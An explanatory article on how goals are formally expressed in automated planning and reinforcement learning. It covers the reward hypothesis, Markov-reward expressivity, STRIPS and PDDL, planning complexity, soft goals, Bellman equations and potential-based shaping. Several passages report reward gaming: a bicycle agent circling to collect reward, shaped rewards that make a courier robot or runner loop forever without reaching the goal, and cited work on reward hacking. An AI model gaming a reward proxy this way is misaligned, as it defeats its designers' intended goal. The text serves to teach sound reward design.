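# Formal representations of goals in planning and reinforcement learning, and the goals they cannot express

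## Goals, behaviour and what it means to express a goal

Automated planning and reinforcement learning are branches of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions to reach a goal. A planner starts from a description of the world and works out a course of action before acting. A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives a number after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Both need someone to write the goal in a formal notation first. Planners usually take a description of the states of the world that count as success, while reinforcement learners usually take a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. Researchers have also written goals as formulas of temporal logic, as programs that score a record of behaviour, and as the verdicts of a trained judge. Any such notation is a goal language, and each one makes some goals easy to state, some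 awkward and some impossible.

To show that a formal language cannot express a goal, we need to define the goal independently of the language and specify what counts as expressing it correctly. Under one common definition of correct expression, a reward function can express almost any task, but under a stricter one it cannot express some tasks even in a world with two rooms.

### Agents, environments and a courier robot

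In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto divide every problem into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. Anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, so a robot's motors and sensors are part of the environment even though they are part of its body. The rule that computes the agent's reward also belongs to the environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state.

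One example is a courier robot in a building with three rooms in a row, from left to right: the Dock, the Hall and the Office. The robot starts at the Dock, where a parcel lies on the floor, and must bring the parcel to the Office. It has four actions: move left, move right, pick up and put down. An impossible action, such as moving left from the Dock, changes nothing. The state consists of the robot's room and the parcel's place (on the Dock floor, on the Hall floor or in the robot's grip). This gives nine states, plus a tenth that ends the run, in which the parcel lies on the Office floor. The quickest delivery takes four steps: pick up, right, right, put down.

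A Markov decision process (MDP) models this kind of situation by listing the states, the actions, the rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In the plain version of the courier's world, those probabilities are all 0 or 1. If the door sometimes stuck, moving right from the Hall might work nine times in ten. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include every fact about the past that affects the future. If the courier's state left out the parcel's location, the model would stop being Markov, because the effect of "put down" in the Office would depend on whether the robot had picked anything up earlier.

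A policy is a rule for acting. The simplest kind is deterministic and assigns one action to each state. With nine states and four actions, the courier has 4⁹ = 262,144 such policies. A policy may also choose actions at random with fixed probabilities, or depend on the history, the full sequence of what the agent has seen and done so far. A robot on patrol between Dock and Office needs the history because it must leave the Hall to the right on one pass and to the left on the next, although the state is the same both times.

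Rewards add up to a return. If R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on are the rewards on successive steps, the return is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step it lies in the future. Suppose the courier earns 1 for putting the parcel down in the Office and 0 for everything else, with γ at 0.9. A four-step delivery then has a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. A delivery on the tenth step has a return of about 0.387, and a robot that never delivers gets 0. Where chance plays a part, what counts is the expected return, the average over possible courses of events weighted by their probabilities. A policy with the highest expected return is optimal. The courier's reward depends only on the latest step, which makes it a Markov reward, the standard kind in the field.

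### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning assumes that this scheme is general enough. Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ..." as maximizing the expected sum, over time, of a single number that the agent receives. Sutton and Barto admit that this can look limiting, but they defend it by its record in practice, which is evidence of usefulness more than of generality. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the implicit assumptions that the field should loosen.

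John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) argues that, under this definition, solving reinforcement learning would also solve artificial intelligence if the reward hypothesis is true, because an agent that can maximise any reward can pursue any goal. The converse may also hold, since a system that achieved every goal by some other method would still, at least implicitly, be maximising expected reward. But if some goals cannot be faithfully translated into reward, even a perfect reward maximiser would be unable to pursue them.

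As it stands, the hypothesis is too loose to prove or refute, because it doesn't define "well thought of" or "goals and purposes". Bowling and colleagues prove exactly which conditions a preference must meet for the hypothesis to hold, but any such proof requires first deciding what a goal is.

### The form of a goal and its meaning

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow the distinction between form and meaning from linguistics. An active sentence and its passive counterpart differ in form but describe the same event. A goal representation also has a form, which may be a number, a formula or a program, and a meaning, which Abel and Ho interpret as a preference over behaviour, or a ranking of policies. On this view, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because doubling every reward doubles every expected return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

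The courier is a less obvious case. Instead of a reward of 1 for delivery, the robot could receive −1 for every step up to and including delivery. With γ at 0.9, the return under the second reward function is always 9 times the return under the first, minus 10, so both rank all policies identically, including random policies and those with limited memory. With γ at 1, later rewards count in full. Every delivery is then worth 1 under the first function, however long it takes, while a slow delivery is still worse than a fast one under the second. Sutton and Barto set a version of this problem as an exercise, in which a maze robot earns +1 for escaping, with no discounting, and shows no improvement. A reward function therefore has no definite meaning without a rule for adding up the rewards.

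How a goal is expressed matters even when its meaning is fixed. Abel and Ho observe that "eat out less" and "cook at home more" recommend roughly the same behaviour, but that the second is a better place to start planning, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. Markov rewards have a similar practical advantage because they suit dynamic programming, a family of methods that compute how good a state is from how good its neighbours are.

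Form also matters for combining goals. Somebody who wants to run the Boston marathon and also wants to avoid injury will still go for practice runs, but will lengthen them gradually. One cannot in general get such behaviour by mixing the behaviour that suits each goal alone. Abel and Ho's illustration is a rat with a big piece of cheese ahead of it and two small pieces off the direct route. If the rat wants the big piece and the small blue one, its best path bends past the blue one. If it wants the big piece and the small pink one, its best path bends past the pink one. Average the two paths and the rat walks straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. Combine the goals first, and then work out the best path, and it collects all three. In symbols, with π* for the best policy and ⊕ for combination,

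π*(A) ⊕ π*(B) ≠ π*(A ⊕ B).

To pursue several goals sensibly, an agent has to combine their representations and derive its behaviour from the result. A finished policy does not contain enough information to replace the goal that produced it.

This is close to an objection that Bowling and colleagues raise against purely behavioural definitions of goals. They argue that if a goal is simply a policy, there is hardly anything left for intelligence to do except carry the policy out or rewrite it in another form. They instead define preferences over histories, on what happens rather than on what the agent does, and leave the environment out of the goal. Policies are then ranked by the histories they tend to produce in a given environment. A goal ranks policies in both views, but the two views differ on whether that ranking is the starting point or something the agent has to work out.

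### Three senses of "express"

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward Alice sets. They distinguish two easily confused questions, what a task is and whether a reward can convey it to Bob. The answer to the second depends heavily on the answer to the first.

On the weakest reading, a task is a single policy, and a reward expresses it by making that policy optimal. This is always possible for a deterministic policy that depends only on the state. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) assigns, in each state, a reward of 0 to the action the policy takes and −1 to any other. The policy's return is then 0, the highest possible, and any other action lowers the return. If returns count only from the starting state,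 the chosen policy ties with any policy that differs from it only in states neither of them visits. The courier's four-step delivery passes through four states and leaves five unvisited, with four actions available in each, so 4⁵ = 1,024 deterministic policies are optimal. If a policy must be optimal from every state, only the chosen policy qualifies.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call the question of expressiveness "rather trivial" on this reading, and this seems right. The recipe copies the policy into the reward, so it helps only a designer who already knows the right action in every state. It also leaves out the designer's preferences among suboptimal behaviours. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that contains a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal quickly" identifies the best behaviour but does not specify whether walking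 into the fire is worse than standing still.

A task can also be a set of acceptable policies. The reward must then give every policy in the set a higher return than every policy outside it. The courier's plain delivery reward does this for the task "deliver the parcel". The 1,024 deterministic policies that deliver all have a return of 0.729, and the other 261,120 have a return of 0. Abel and colleagues distinguish a strict version, in which all acceptable policies must tie for the highest return, from a looser one, in which they need only have higher returns than all the unacceptable ones. The looser version can express some tasks that the strict one cannot. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and Alice accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. If the three acceptable policies tie for the highest return, then both actions must be optimal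 in both states, so the forbidden policy ties with them. Under the looser version, Alice can give a slightly lower reward for the second action in both states, which ranks the forbidden policy last. Some other sets cannot be expressed under either version.

On the most demanding reading, a task is a policy order, a ranking of all policies from better to worse, and a reward expresses the task only if it reproduces the whole ranking. Skalse and colleagues give a small example with two rooms. The agent starts in either room with equal probability and chooses at each step which room to be in next, and γ is 0.5. The four deterministic policies are to stay put, to switch rooms every time, to head for the first room, and to head for the second. There are 24 strict rankings of these policies, and Markov rewards can produce only 12 of them. For instance, no Markov reward ranks both staying and switching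 above both of the policies that head for a fixed room.

Suppose a coin toss at the start decides whether the agent heads for the first room or the second. In a second lottery, also drawn once at the start, the agent has a ¾ chance of always staying put and a ¼ chance of always switching rooms. The expected discounted count of each move from each room is the same in both lotteries. A Markov reward assigns a fixed reward to each move from each room, so it must give both lotteries the same expected return. It therefore cannot rank both policies in one lottery above both policies in the other.

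The full order is needed, even if one only wants good behaviour, because training rarely reaches the optimum. Sutton and Barto say that agents seldom learn an optimal policy. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and they estimated in 2018 that solving it exactly would take the fastest computers thousands of years. Skalse and colleagues describe training as a search through a sequence of candidate policies that tends towards higher reward and may stop anywhere. In practice, the reward's ranking of the candidates along the way is therefore what matters.

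Two reward functions can have the same best policy but rank other policies very differently. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, while the robot receives a reward of 1 for each. Cleaning all three rooms is best under both reward functions. But if the robot can't clean all three, it will choose the attic and bedroom over the kitchen alone, although the owner would prefer the kitchen.

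Suppose a designer keeps the reward of 1 for delivery and, to encourage progress, adds 0.1 each time the courier robot sets the parcel down in the Hall. With γ at 0.9, direct delivery is still the best policy, with a return of 0.729, so the reward still expresses the goal on the first reading of "express". But a robot that stays in the Hall for ever, setting the parcel down and picking it up again, has a return of about 0.43, while one that wanders about and delivers on the tenth step has a return of 0.387. A training run that stops early could replace a robot that delivers slowly with one that never delivers, because the second has the higher return.

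Skalse and Abate adopt the third reading because only a reward that orders policies correctly is robustly safe to train on when nobody can predict which imperfect policy training will produce. This cautious standard is probably stricter than most training runs need. Skalse and colleagues concede the same about their own closely related condition, which counts any pair of policies in the wrong order as a failure, however unlikely training is to encounter them. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to learn to solve climate change, so it does little harm if the dishwashing reward ranks a policy that solves climate change too low.

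## Goals as target states in automated planning

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced the standard notation for goals as target states in 1971 with their planner STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), and most planning languages in use today descend from it. A goal in this notation is either met or not met. There is no obvious way to express partial success, or that one goal matters more than another, but a modeller can still represent both within the notation.

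### The courier task in STRIPS and PDDL

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, defines a STRIPS problem by four things: a finite set of conditions, each of them true or false at any moment; the conditions that are true at the start; a set of actions; and the goals, which are conditions that must be true or false at the end. A state is the set of conditions that are true in it. Each action has preconditions, which must hold for it to have any effect, and postconditions, which are the conditions it makes true (its "add" list) or false (its "delete" list). If the preconditions hold in state S, the next state is

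(S ∪ add) \ delete,

or S plus everything the action makes true, minus everything it makes false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state in which the goals hold.

Most planners read such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998. A PDDL description has a domain part, which covers the kinds of fact and action, and a problem part, which covers the objects, the initial state and the goal. For the courier robot, the two parts could look like this:

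```
(define (domain courier)
  (:predicates (next ?a ?b) (robot-at ?r) (parcel-at ?r) (holding))
  (:action move
    :parameters (?from ?to)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (next ?from ?to))
    :effect (and (robot-at ?to) (not (robot-at ?from))))
  (:action pick-up
    :parameters (?r)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r) (parcel-at ?r))
    :effect (and (holding) (not (parcel-at ?r))))
  (:action put-down
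    :parameters (?r)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r) (holding))
    :effect (and (parcel-at ?r) (not (holding)))))

(define (problem deliver)
  (:domain courier)
  (:objects dock hall office)
  (:init (next dock hall) (next hall dock)
         (next hall office) (next office hall)
         (robot-at dock) (parcel-at dock))
  (:goal (parcel-at office)))
```

Names with a question mark are variables, which the planner replaces with rooms. Seven conditions can change: three for the robot's room, three for the parcel lying on a floor and one for the robot's grip. That makes 2⁷ = 128 combinations, but only 12 can occur, because the robot is always in one of three rooms and the parcel is always on one of three floors or in the robot's grip. The goal is a single condition that doesn't specify the robot's room, so three of the 12 states satisfy it.

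The four-step delivery is a plan, and checking it takes only bookkeeping:

| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | robot-at dock, parcel-at dock |
| pick-up dock | robot-at dock, parcel-at dock | robot-at dock, holding |
| move dock hall | robot-at dock, next dock hall | robot-at hall, holding |
| move hall office | robot-at hall, next hall office | robot-at office, holding |
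| put-down office | robot-at office, holding | robot-at office, parcel-at office |

Each action's preconditions hold in the state before it, and the last state contains the goal.

### Searching with a goal formula

Because the goal is a formula, a planner can work backward from it. The only action that makes "parcel-at office" true is putting the parcel down in the Office, which requires the robot to be there holding the parcel. These two conditions become the new goals. Moving from the Hall to the Office would satisfy both if the robot were already in the Hall with the parcel, and two more backward steps lead to the initial state. A reinforcement learner with the courier's delivery reward has no such starting point, because its reward is zero until it first happens to deliver the parcel.

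A planner can also search forward from the initial state if it has a way to tell which states are closer to the goal. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) describes a planner that estimates the distance to the goal by solving a relaxed problem and counting the actions in the solution. The relaxed problem removes the actions' delete lists, so no action makes a fact false, and a robot that moves from the Dock to the Hall is then in both rooms at once. For the courier's delivery, the estimate is 4, which is the true distance. If the robot must also finish at the Dock, the true distance is 6 but the estimate is still 4, because in the relaxed problem the robot never stops being at the Dock.

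The relaxed problem is easy to solve because conditions stay true once they become true. The planner lists what could be true after one step, then after two, and so on until all the goals appear. It then works backward through these lists once, choosing an action for each condition it needs. No action can undo another's effects, so the planner never has to revise a choice, and the time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is much harder, as *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) explains, so FF accepts one that may be longer than necessary.

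Extracting a whole plan avoids the double counting that can occur when a planner estimates each goal separately and adds the results. In one of Hoffmann and Nebel's examples, two goals each need one action of their own, and both actions need the same preparatory step. The earlier planner HSP adds the distances to the two goals and gets 2 + 2 = 4. FF extracts a plan in which the shared step appears once, and gets the correct answer, 3.

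If the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the real one, and *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) uses this to discard states that cannot lead to the goal. But the relaxed problem can have a solution when the real one has none. Suppose the robot can enter the Office but not leave it, and it must deliver the parcel and finish at the Dock. The relaxed problem still has its four-step solution, although the real task is impossible.

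### Validation and shared benchmarks

A PDDL goal also allows a program to check a plan without any information about how the planner works. The standard validator, described in *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), counts a plan as valid if every action can be executed when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal. Automatic checking was essential in the third International Planning Competition, where entrants produced over 5,000 plans (Howey and Long, 2003, *Validating plans with continuous effects*). Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found bugs in existing validators and built one that they proved correct for a fragment of PDDL, using the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL.

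The International Planning Competition has run every two or three years since 1998. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) reports 65 entries in that year's classical tracks, where the effect of every action is certain and the planner has full information. One track tested whether planners could find a plan with the lowest possible cost. Another accepted any valid plan but scored it by C*/C, where C is the plan's cost and C* is the cost of a reference plan, so a plan with twice the reference cost scored ½. The organisers ranked successful plans by cost, a measure they added to the goal.

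Researchers can compare very different planning systems by giving them tasks in a common language and checking their plans independently. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) reran planners from past competitions on modern computers and found steady progress over 28 years. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gave 360 new PDDL tasks to language models and conventional planners, and checked the models' plans with VAL. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the best conventional planner solved 234. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had solved none and GPT-5 solved 205. When the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. The language models used far more computing power, and the tasks required a valid plan but not an optimal one.

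### How hard planning can get

Checking a plan is easy relative to its length, but finding one can be extremely hard. Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. "Complete" means that planning is among the hardest of these problems, so a fast method for planning would yield a fast method for all of them.

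Planning needs no more memory than this. With n conditions, there are at most 2ⁿ states. The shortest plan never visits the same state twice, because the loop could be cut out, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. A program can look for such a plan by trying every state as a possible midpoint, then searching for each half in the same way. Each split halves the maximum length, so after about n splits only single steps remain. The program may run for an enormous time, but it only has to remember about n midpoints at once.

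For the other half of the proof, Bylander translates any computation by a machine with limited memory into a planning problem. The conditions record the symbol in each memory cell, the machine's position and its internal state, and three actions simulate each step. The goal is that the machine accepts its input. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts, so a planner that always answered quickly could also quickly predict the outcome of any such computation.

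Plans can be exponentially long. For example, n conditions can represent the digits of a binary counter, all false at the start, with one action for each digit. Each action requires its digit to be false and all lower digits to be true, and it makes its digit true and the lower ones false. At most one action is possible in each state, so the only way to make every digit true is to count all the way up, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps. With 30 conditions, the plan has over a billion steps, although the goal is only a list of those 30 conditions.

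Bylander shows which restrictions help and which don't:

| Restriction on actions | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| At most two preconditions, all positive, and two postconditions | PSPACE-complete |
| One postcondition, any preconditions | PSPACE-complete |
| No action makes a condition false | NP-complete |
| No action makes a condition false or requires one to be false | Polynomial |
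| One postcondition, only positive preconditions | Polynomial |
| One precondition, and a fixed limit on the number of goals | Polynomial |
| No preconditions | Polynomial |

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If actions never make anything false, a plan needs at most one step per condition, so it is short enough to check quickly. Finding it can still be hard, because making one condition true may block an action that requires it to be false. If actions also never require a condition to be false, a planner can apply every available action until nothing new becomes true, which is why FF's relaxed problems are easy.

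Even when each action has only one precondition and one effect, the complexity of planning is not fully known. This case is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP, but researchers don't know whether it belongs to NP. It would if the length of the shortest plans grew at most polynomially with the size of the problem. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) showed by exhaustive computation that the maximum length of a shortest plan is 29 actions with five conditions and 39 with six. With seven, they found a problem whose shortest plan has 50 actions, but they could not rule out a problem that needs more.

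These results concern the hardest problems of each type. The courier's task is trivial, even though its actions belong in the first row of the table. Apart from the fixed facts about which rooms are adjacent, they have at most two preconditions, all positive, and two postconditions. Hoffmann and Nebel observe that in almost all the benchmark domains of their time, a planner could in principle find some plan in polynomial time. The worst case rules out a guarantee for every goal one can write, but we can infer little from it about the goals people usually write.

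### Goals as preferences with all else equal

A yes-or-no goal gives a planner no reason to prefer a four-step delivery to a forty-step one. If somebody locks the Office, the goal also gives no reason to prefer leaving the parcel in the Hall, next to its destination, to leaving it at the Dock. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) points out that goals don't help a planner choose among plans that succeed, and don't help at all when no plan can succeed.

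Wellman and Doyle argue that a goal is not a preference for every outcome that satisfies it over every outcome that doesn't. They give the example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Many outcomes in which it has bananas are worse than many in which it doesn't, because it may get them slowly, get bad ones, or slip on a peel along the way.

They propose instead that a goal is a preference with all else equal. Describe each outcome by whether it satisfies the goal γ and by everything else that matters, β. Then γ is a goal if

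(γ, β) ≽ (not γ, β)

for every β that is possible both with and without γ, where ≽ means "is at least as good as". For a strict goal, the preference must be strict for at least one β. The monkey would rather have bananas than not have them on the same day, with the same bruises. It need not accept any number of bruises for a banana.

Now suppose the courier's battery lasts five steps, and the robot's owner wants the parcel to end up in the Office and the robot to end up on its charger at the Dock. Delivery takes four steps and the return another two, so the robot can achieve either goal but not both. If nothing else about the outcome matters, achieving both goals is at least as good as achieving one, which is at least as good as achieving neither. But this ordering does not rank a delivered parcel with a stranded robot against a charged robot with an undelivered parcel, which are the two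 outcomes the robot has to choose between.

The two goals alone do not determine whether delivery or charging matters more. An owner who values delivery at 3 and charging at 1 has the same goals as an owner who values delivery at 1 and charging at 3. Wellman and Doyle prove in general that, when all combinations of goals are possible, goals justify ranking one outcome above another only if every preference order compatible with those goals ranks them that way. With two goals, five of the six pairs of outcomes can be ranked. The share falls quickly as goals are added, to about 11 per cent with ten goals, because one outcome can rank above another only if it satisfies every goal that the other satisfies.

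This reading also has a weakness, because whether something is a goal can depend on how one describes the outcomes. Someone may prefer to wear a raincoat when it rains but not when it is dry. If "wearing a raincoat" and "out in the rain" are separate features, wearing a raincoat isn't a goal, because the preference reverses with the weather. Wellman and Doyle describe the same outcomes using different features, so that only when it is raining can one change whether the person wears a raincoat while keeping all else equal. Under that description, wearing a raincoat is a goal. One of their remedies is to look for the more fundamental goal, here staying dry.

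They also show that the parts of a combined goal need not be goals themselves. A family may want to sell its old house and buy a new one, but would rather do neither than only one of them. A planner that treats the sale as valuable on its own may leave the family homeless. Splitting a goal into subgoals, as planners usually do, is therefore a sound way to search for a complete plan, but the subgoals achieved are a poor measure of an incomplete plan's value.

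Wellman and Doyle treat preferences as fundamental and goals as a useful approximation to them. Goals focus a planner's search on a few features of the outcome and determine when it can stop. Choosing between conflicting goals requires additional information about how much each one matters.

### Soft goals and how to remove them

Soft goals provide a place for that information. A soft goal is one that a plan may leave unmet at a stated cost. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, give each action a in a plan π a cost c(a) and each soft goal p a positive value u(p). The utility of the plan is

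u(π) = (sum of u(p) over the soft goals that π achieves) − (sum of the costs of its actions).

Keyder and Geffner show that soft goals add no expressive power, even though the planner has to decide which of them to pursue as well as how to achieve them. They translate, or "compile", any problem with soft goals into one that has only ordinary goals and action costs.

Give the courier a full battery again, so that it can both deliver and return. Each ordinary action costs 1. The parcel's being in the Office is worth 10, and the robot's being at the Dock is worth 1. The compilation adds the following pieces:

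- For each soft goal p, a new compulsory goal p′, which means that the plan has accounted for p.
- An action collect(p), which costs nothing, requires p to be true and makes p′ true.
- An action forgo(p), which costs u(p), requires p to be false and also makes p′ true.
- An action "end", which costs nothing and switches the problem permanently from normal mode to end mode. Ordinary actions work only in normal mode, and collect and forgo only in end mode.

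The "end" action ensures that only the final state counts. Without it, the robot could collect the value of being at the Dock before setting off and never come back. If the robot delivers the parcel and stays in the Office, the compiled plan has seven actions: pick up, move, move, put down, end, collect the delivery, forgo the return. Its cost is 4 for the ordinary actions plus 1 for the missed goal.

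| Plan | Action cost | Utility | Cost after compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Deliver and stay | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Deliver and return | 6 | 11 − 6 = 5 | 6 + 0 = 6 |

In every row, the utility and the compiled cost add up to 11, the total value of the soft goals. This is no accident. The compiled plan π′ pays for its ordinary actions and for each soft goal it misses, and the value of the missed goals is the total value minus the value of those achieved. So

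cost(π′) = (sum of all u(p)) − u(π).

The total is the same for every plan, so ranking plans from lowest to highest cost gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest utility. Because the compilation preserves the ranking of all plans, it meets the strictest of the standards that Abel and colleagues and Skalse and colleagues use to judge reward functions.

The compilation also worked well in practice. Keyder and Geffner used 180 problems from the 2008 competition's track for soft goals. The track's winner, a specialised planner, had solved 71 of them optimally, while an ordinary planner solved 78 of the compiled versions. In a separate test of planners that need not find an optimal plan, an ordinary planner produced the best plan on nearly 90 per cent of 110 problems. An earlier experiment by other researchers had favoured a specialised planner. Keyder and Geffner attribute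 that result to an uninformative distance estimate and to the lack of a small refinement that makes the planner account for the soft goals in a fixed order. Without this refinement, the planner may waste time on equivalent orders, and ten soft goals have over 3.6 million of them.

The method extends to penalties and to combinations of conditions. A penalty of 10 for leaving the parcel in the Hall is equivalent, up to a constant, to a value of 10 for not leaving it there. The family with two houses can put a value on completing both the sale and the purchase, and a penalty on completing only one. In principle, a modeller can reproduce any numerical ranking of final states by attaching a value to a description of each state. That could take up to 2ⁿ descriptions, so some preferences will be impractical to write down even though the language can express them.

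Target-state planning can therefore represent degrees of satisfaction and priorities among goals, as long as they concern the final state and someone can supply the numbers. Requirements on the course of the plan, such as visiting the Hall before the Office, need additional machinery.

Howey and colleagues use "soft goals" in a different sense, for goals in real projects that no planning language can express because they are, for example, political, ambiguous, prioritised, secret or changeable. But planning languages can express priorities that have been given numbers, and secrecy hinders sharing a goal more than formalising it. Ambiguity does hinder formalising a goal, because there is no settled set of final states to describe. In their work on planning space operations, Howey and colleagues left soft goals to human planners, who drew up the plans. VAL could still check whether each action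 in a plan was executable and suggest repairs if it was not.

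## Goals as rewards in reinforcement learning

Keyder and Geffner's planner adds up the value of its soft goals once, at the end of the plan. A reinforcement learning agent instead receives a reward at every step, which lets it solve a long problem one step at a time, even when its actions have uncertain effects. Designers can also add rewards for signs of progress, which is an easy way to help the agent learn but can change the goal.

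### The Bellman equation

Suppose the courier robot has no parcel and only has to walk from the Dock to the Office. It receives a reward of 1 on entering the Office, which ends the run, and 0 for every other step. As before, γ is 0.9. Any return splits into the first reward and everything after it:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … = R₁ + γ(R₂ + γR₃ + …).

The bracket is the return from the next state onward. Because the process is Markov, the best return the agent can still obtain depends only on that state. Write V*(s) for the highest expected return from state s, which is the state's optimal value. Then

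V*(s) = max over actions a of E[R + γV*(s′)],

where R is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state and E is the average over chance. This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It defines the value of each state in terms of the values of the states one step away.

Value iteration turns the equation into a procedure. Start with any guess for the values, apply the right-hand side to every state, and repeat. Starting from 0, the courier's values settle after two sweeps:

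| Sweep | Dock | Hall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first sweep, only the Hall's value changes, because the Hall is the only place from which the robot can enter the Office in one step. In the second, the Dock's value becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, from moving right into the Hall. One step of look-ahead is now enough to find the best policy. At the Dock, moving right is worth 0.9, while every other action leaves the robot in place and is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

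A bad first guess delays the answer but doesn't change it. If both rooms start at 5, each seems valuable only because the robot could stay in a room whose guessed value is 5. Each sweep multiplies that false value by 0.9, and after 17 sweeps the values are again 1 and 0.9. The lecture notes *MDP Basics* give the general result that, for any γ below 1, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and a policy that always takes the best action according to that solution is optimal.

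Value iteration saves more computation, compared with checking every policy, as the problem gets longer. In a corridor with ten rooms before the Office and four actions in each room, the robot has 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies. Value iteration needs ten sweeps over the ten rooms and four actions, or 400 small calculations.

All this depends on attaching rewards to single steps. Suppose the robot earned its reward only if it had visited the Dock twice before entering the Office. The Hall would then have no single value, because its value would depend on where the robot had already been. The designer could add a count of visits to the state, but in general the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason for studying Markov rewards.

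### Two jobs for one reward

Value iteration requires a model of the environment. A reinforcement learner usually has none, so it estimates Q*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it moves its estimate towards R + γ max Q*(s′, a′), where R and s′ are the reward and next state it just observed. Until the robot first enters the Office, every estimate stays at 0, so the estimates don't favor any action over another.

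*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a problem in which an agent is very unlikely to reach the goal by chance. A state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 for every step until the row matches a randomly chosen target. Each attempt lasts n steps. With 40 bits, the agent sees at most 41 of about 1.1 trillion states per attempt, so it will almost certainly never receive a reward other than −1. Methods that encourage the agent to visit unfamiliar states don't help, because there are too many states.

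Abel and colleagues, following earlier work by Jonathan Sorg, distinguish between using reward to define a task and using it to provide "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn the task. In the bit problem, a reward of −1 until success defines the task well but doesn't help the agent learn it. A reward equal to minus the number of wrong bits does help, because each correct flip immediately increases it. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, call rewards like the first sparse and those like the second dense.

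The agent maximises the sum of all the rewards it receives, whatever the designer meant each one to do. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

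Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with a short line of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Each round trip then yields a net reward of 1, so without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than it could by finishing.

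### Bonuses that leave the goal unchanged

Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish the Boston Marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, tries to beat the previous day's time. They point out that the runner must also be averse to backsliding, since otherwise the best policy is to improve, slip back and improve again.

For example, suppose the runner's marathon time is 4:20, and each day the runner can make it ten minutes faster or ten minutes slower. Reaching 3:50 earns 10 and ends the run. If every improvement also earns a bonus of 4, improving three days in a row gives a return of 18.9 with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Alternating forever between 4:20 and 4:10 gives a higher return, 21.1, although the runner never reaches 3:50.

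Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, found which bonuses are safe. Give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each step from s to s′ add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The potential of a state that ends the run is 0. Their theorem is that adding F never changes which policies are optimal.

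For the runner, suppose the potential is 0 at 4:20, 4 at 4:10 and 8 at 4:00. Improving from 4:20 to 4:10 adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Slipping back the next day subtracts 4, which a day's discounting reduces to 3.6, so the total added reward for the loop is 0.

| Policy | Reward for the goal only | With a bonus of 4 per improvement | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
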